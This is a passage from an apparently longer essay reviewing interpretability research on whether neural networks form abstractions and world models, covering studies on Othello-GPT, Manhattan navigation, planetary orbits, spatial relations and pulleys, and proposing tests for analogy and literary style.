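| 100 different tokens, ten rules | yes | 95% |

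The rows on vocabulary are the most important because those networks all solved the task. With 50 tokens, only about 11 million prompts are possible, and the network trained on two million of them, so partial memories and token statistics could explain much of its success. The comparison between two rules and ten is less clean because the ten rules were patterns of five items, such as ABCBA, which also changed the length of the examples.

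Li and Webb measured these flip rates when each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they kept training the 50-token and 100-token networks, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. The networks had replaced a statistical solution with the abstract one while their scores barely changed, so copies of one network saved at different times can reach the same accuracy using different solutions.

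A smaller network skipped the statistical phase. With 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96 per cent by the time it solved the task, compared with zero at the same stage for the 12-layer network, which has 86 million parameters. This is good support for Hinton's view that limited capacity pushes a network towards shared structure, at least on a task this small.

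The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb altered three features of the transformer that might have helped it handle symbols, and flip rates stayed at 90 to 100 per cent. They also trained five multilayer perceptrons, plain networks with no attention, on 10,000 tokens. All five reached 100 per cent, but needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. How a multilayer perceptron implements the rule is still unknown.

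The effect of biased data also appeared in a task where the network is given a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must output "tall". Letting each token serve only as a name or only as an attribute lowered the flip rate from 100 to 44 per cent.

Even for ABA patterns, where the evidence for an abstraction inside language models is best, it is too strong to say that success requires the abstraction. It is more accurate to say that success makes the abstraction likely, because varied data favoured the abstract solution, and a language model's training text is far more varied than anything in these experiments. But the variety that helped here was the same token appearing in different roles. In a language model's training text, "king" appears in all sorts of relations, but "thou" appears mostly in old texts and imitations of them, and Melville's sentences are often about ships.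 Li and Webb did not study style, but this resembles the biased training data in their experiments, so their results are less reassuring about style than about analogy.

### Othello from a list of moves

Board games let researchers compare a network's internal state with the actual state of the board. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move.

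*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether sequence prediction leads only to "surface statistics" or also to a model of the process behind the sequence. It studied Othello-GPT, a transformer that is given lists of Othello moves but not the board or the rules. Its moves are legal more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers could read the board from its activations, and when they edited the represented board, the predicted moves changed to match.

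Reading the board became easier once researchers found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe using these categories reads the board almost perfectly. By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this is a causal world model. It is also a learned one, since no weighted sum of the moves can keep track of all the colour changes.

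*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network encoded the Othello board linearly, but that only deeper networks used this encoding to choose moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples. The models had also learned similar features, so the encoding is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But this similarity is not evidence that all the models use the encoding, since the one-layer network in the earlier study had one and did not use it to choose moves.

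Other researchers found that Othello-GPT seems to work out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved on A4, with an opposing disc on B4 and the player's own disc on C4, then B4 changes to the player's color. The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside these rules, but their best guess was a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules in individual neurons, and also describes a two-step process in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

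These findings are compatible because whether a network has a world model depends on what it represents, however messy the computation. A patchwork of local rules can produce an accurate representation of the board, but it may fail on unusual positions that a general rule would handle. The patchwork therefore matters most on positions outside the training data.

The choice of training games affects how coherent a network's representation of the board is. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. Both did well on standard tests. But the championship network usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it broke down immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The network trained on synthetic games handled both situations well.

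In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move sequences, then repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on a representation of the board, it should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for telling boards apart, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained transformer.

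The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which its training rewarded it least for telling apart. Yet it had learned a good deal about the board. After fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs, it reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained network. The network could use what it had learned about the board, but that knowledge did not determine how it generalised from a hundred arbitrary labels.

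### Good directions and a bad map

The best-known case of success with an incoherent world model is also from the 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues. They represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on routes through it, each written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest after random changes to street lengths, and some were random walks.

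To test for coherence, the researchers took two routes that had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checked whether the network accepted the same continuations after both. A perfect score on this test is 1 in the table. For the detours, they replaced an average of one in ten of the network's turns with a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours |
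|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time, and a probe could usually identify its location. But a few detours ruined its routes, much as reversed roles ruined the scores of Li and Webb's biased networks. In both cases, more varied training data led to a more robust solution.

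Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain these streets, because when they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Still, the network handled most detours, so an incoherent map can be good enough for a demanding task.

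In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the map by training networks to predict several turns ahead. Used alone, this training can encourage illegal shortcuts, because the network learns to link places that share a destination even if no street connects them. They therefore also trained the network's predictions to match the internal states it would reach along the real route. On the shortest-path data, the score for continuing routes to the same place in the same way rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1 per cent detours rose from 69 to 73 per cent. Activations for two routes to the same place became much more alike, with cosine similarity rising from 0.69 to 0.85, so similar representations evidently do not guarantee similar behaviour.

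The 2024 paper also covers general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two lists of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored 0.21 for consistency. Current models may well be more consistent, but a perfect score on puzzles with a fixed arrangement would not show that they are.

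### Kepler without Newton

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

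They gave a smaller version of the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of the time. Each prompt included a planet's positions and ten values of the force, but didn't identify the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can certainly state Newton's law, so their trouble was recognising that it applied.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with an unrelated random vector. The transformer had to learn from data which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

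Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with a score of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probe scored 0.999 on the force and recovered the ellipse less well.

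The reason is that two positions are too few to fit an ellipse easily, but they are enough for Newton's method. If Δt is the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration.

For example, suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its speed is also 1, and Δt = 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). Gravity accelerates it towards the sun by (−1, 0). The formula gives (2, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) + 0.04 × (−1, 0) = (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimals.

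Finding no Newtonian force in a network therefore doesn't show that the network has no world model. An ellipse is an accurate and abstract description of an orbit, and the networks that used it made better predictions over long periods. But it doesn't describe forces, so it is little help with a new question about them. The reply is also limited because Liu and colleagues relied on probes, without testing whether the network used the force it represented. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, so the network never had to infer it.

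### Cups above tables

Tests of language models on everyday physical scenes give similarly mixed results. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Probes identified the relation almost perfectly. When the researchers reduced the activations to a few main dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of the directions for "above" and "right" closely matched the direction for "diagonally above and to the right" (cosine 0.99). In the full activations, the match was much looser (0.39).

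They then added these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all tests for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 per cent for "right", in 62 per cent for "in front" and in 5 per cent for "behind". Overall, steering worked 74.3 per cent of the time.

The sentences already contain the word "above", so the relation fails the "learned" condition, which excludes anything a simple function can read from the input. The steering test has a similar weakness, because a vector that merely made the word "above" more likely would pass. A stronger test would move the cup above the table and then ask what the cup would hit if dropped. The experiment also covered only static scenes.

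Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, chose problems whose answers depend on how the parts of a scene connect. They described pulley systems in drawing code and asked GPT-4-era models and Claude 3 Opus for each system's mechanical advantage, which is how many times it multiplies the pulling force. The possible answers ranged from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
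| State the mechanical advantage | 23–26% | 20% |
| Choose between a working system and a jumble of the same parts | 80.7% | 50% |
| Choose between a working system and a connected one that transfers no force | 50.8% | 50% |

The models' estimates of mechanical advantage rose with the number of pulleys, even though some pulleys only redirected the rope. Counting pulleys is a reasonable shortcut because systems with more of them usually have a greater advantage. The models could also recognize when pulleys were jumbled, so they represented something about the arrangement, but they couldn't trace the force through a system that looked right. As in the Connect Four example, the rule worked in most cases, so its weakness appeared only when the test included exceptions.

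These models are old, and Robertson and Wolff studied only the models' answers. If a current model solved the third task, that would rule out pulley counting but not show whether the model traces the force or uses a better shortcut.

### Tests that separate the explanations

All these experiments go beyond ordinary success by setting up cases in which an abstraction and a shortcut lead to different results. Researchers have applied some of the same tests to analogy, and fewer to style:

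| Test | Analogy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Change the surface and keep the structure | yes: scrambled alphabets, and stories with misleading settings | yes: little-known writers on new topics, with mostly weak results |
| Reverse an association that held throughout training | yes, in the small networks of Li and Webb | apparently not |
| Change the representation and see whether the answer follows | yes: strong for ABA patterns, and good for antonyms across languages | yes for rhyme; for authorship, only steering, which may not use the model's own representation |
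| Reach the same state in different ways and compare what follows | partly: vectors for one relation differ between question formats | apparently not |
| Force an unexpected step midway | apparently not | apparently not |

The missing tests for style would not be hard to run. To compare different ways of reaching the same state, researchers could give a model two separate sets of samples by one author and ask for the same letter after each. The two letters should be closer in style than letters based on different authors. To test a detour, they could insert a sentence of modern slang halfway through an imitation of Austen. A model that represents her style should return to it, while one that mainly continues the most recent manner will drift toward the slang.

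Reversing an association takes more work, because real authors rarely separate their style from their subjects. Researchers could invent two authors and train small networks on them, as Li and Webb did with tokens. One author would write about whaling in long sentences, and the other about village dances in short ones. The researchers would then ask for the whaling author's account of a dance. A network that had learned only to link dances with short sentences would write short ones. They could also swap the two authors' average activations and count how often the sentences changed length while the subject stayed the same.
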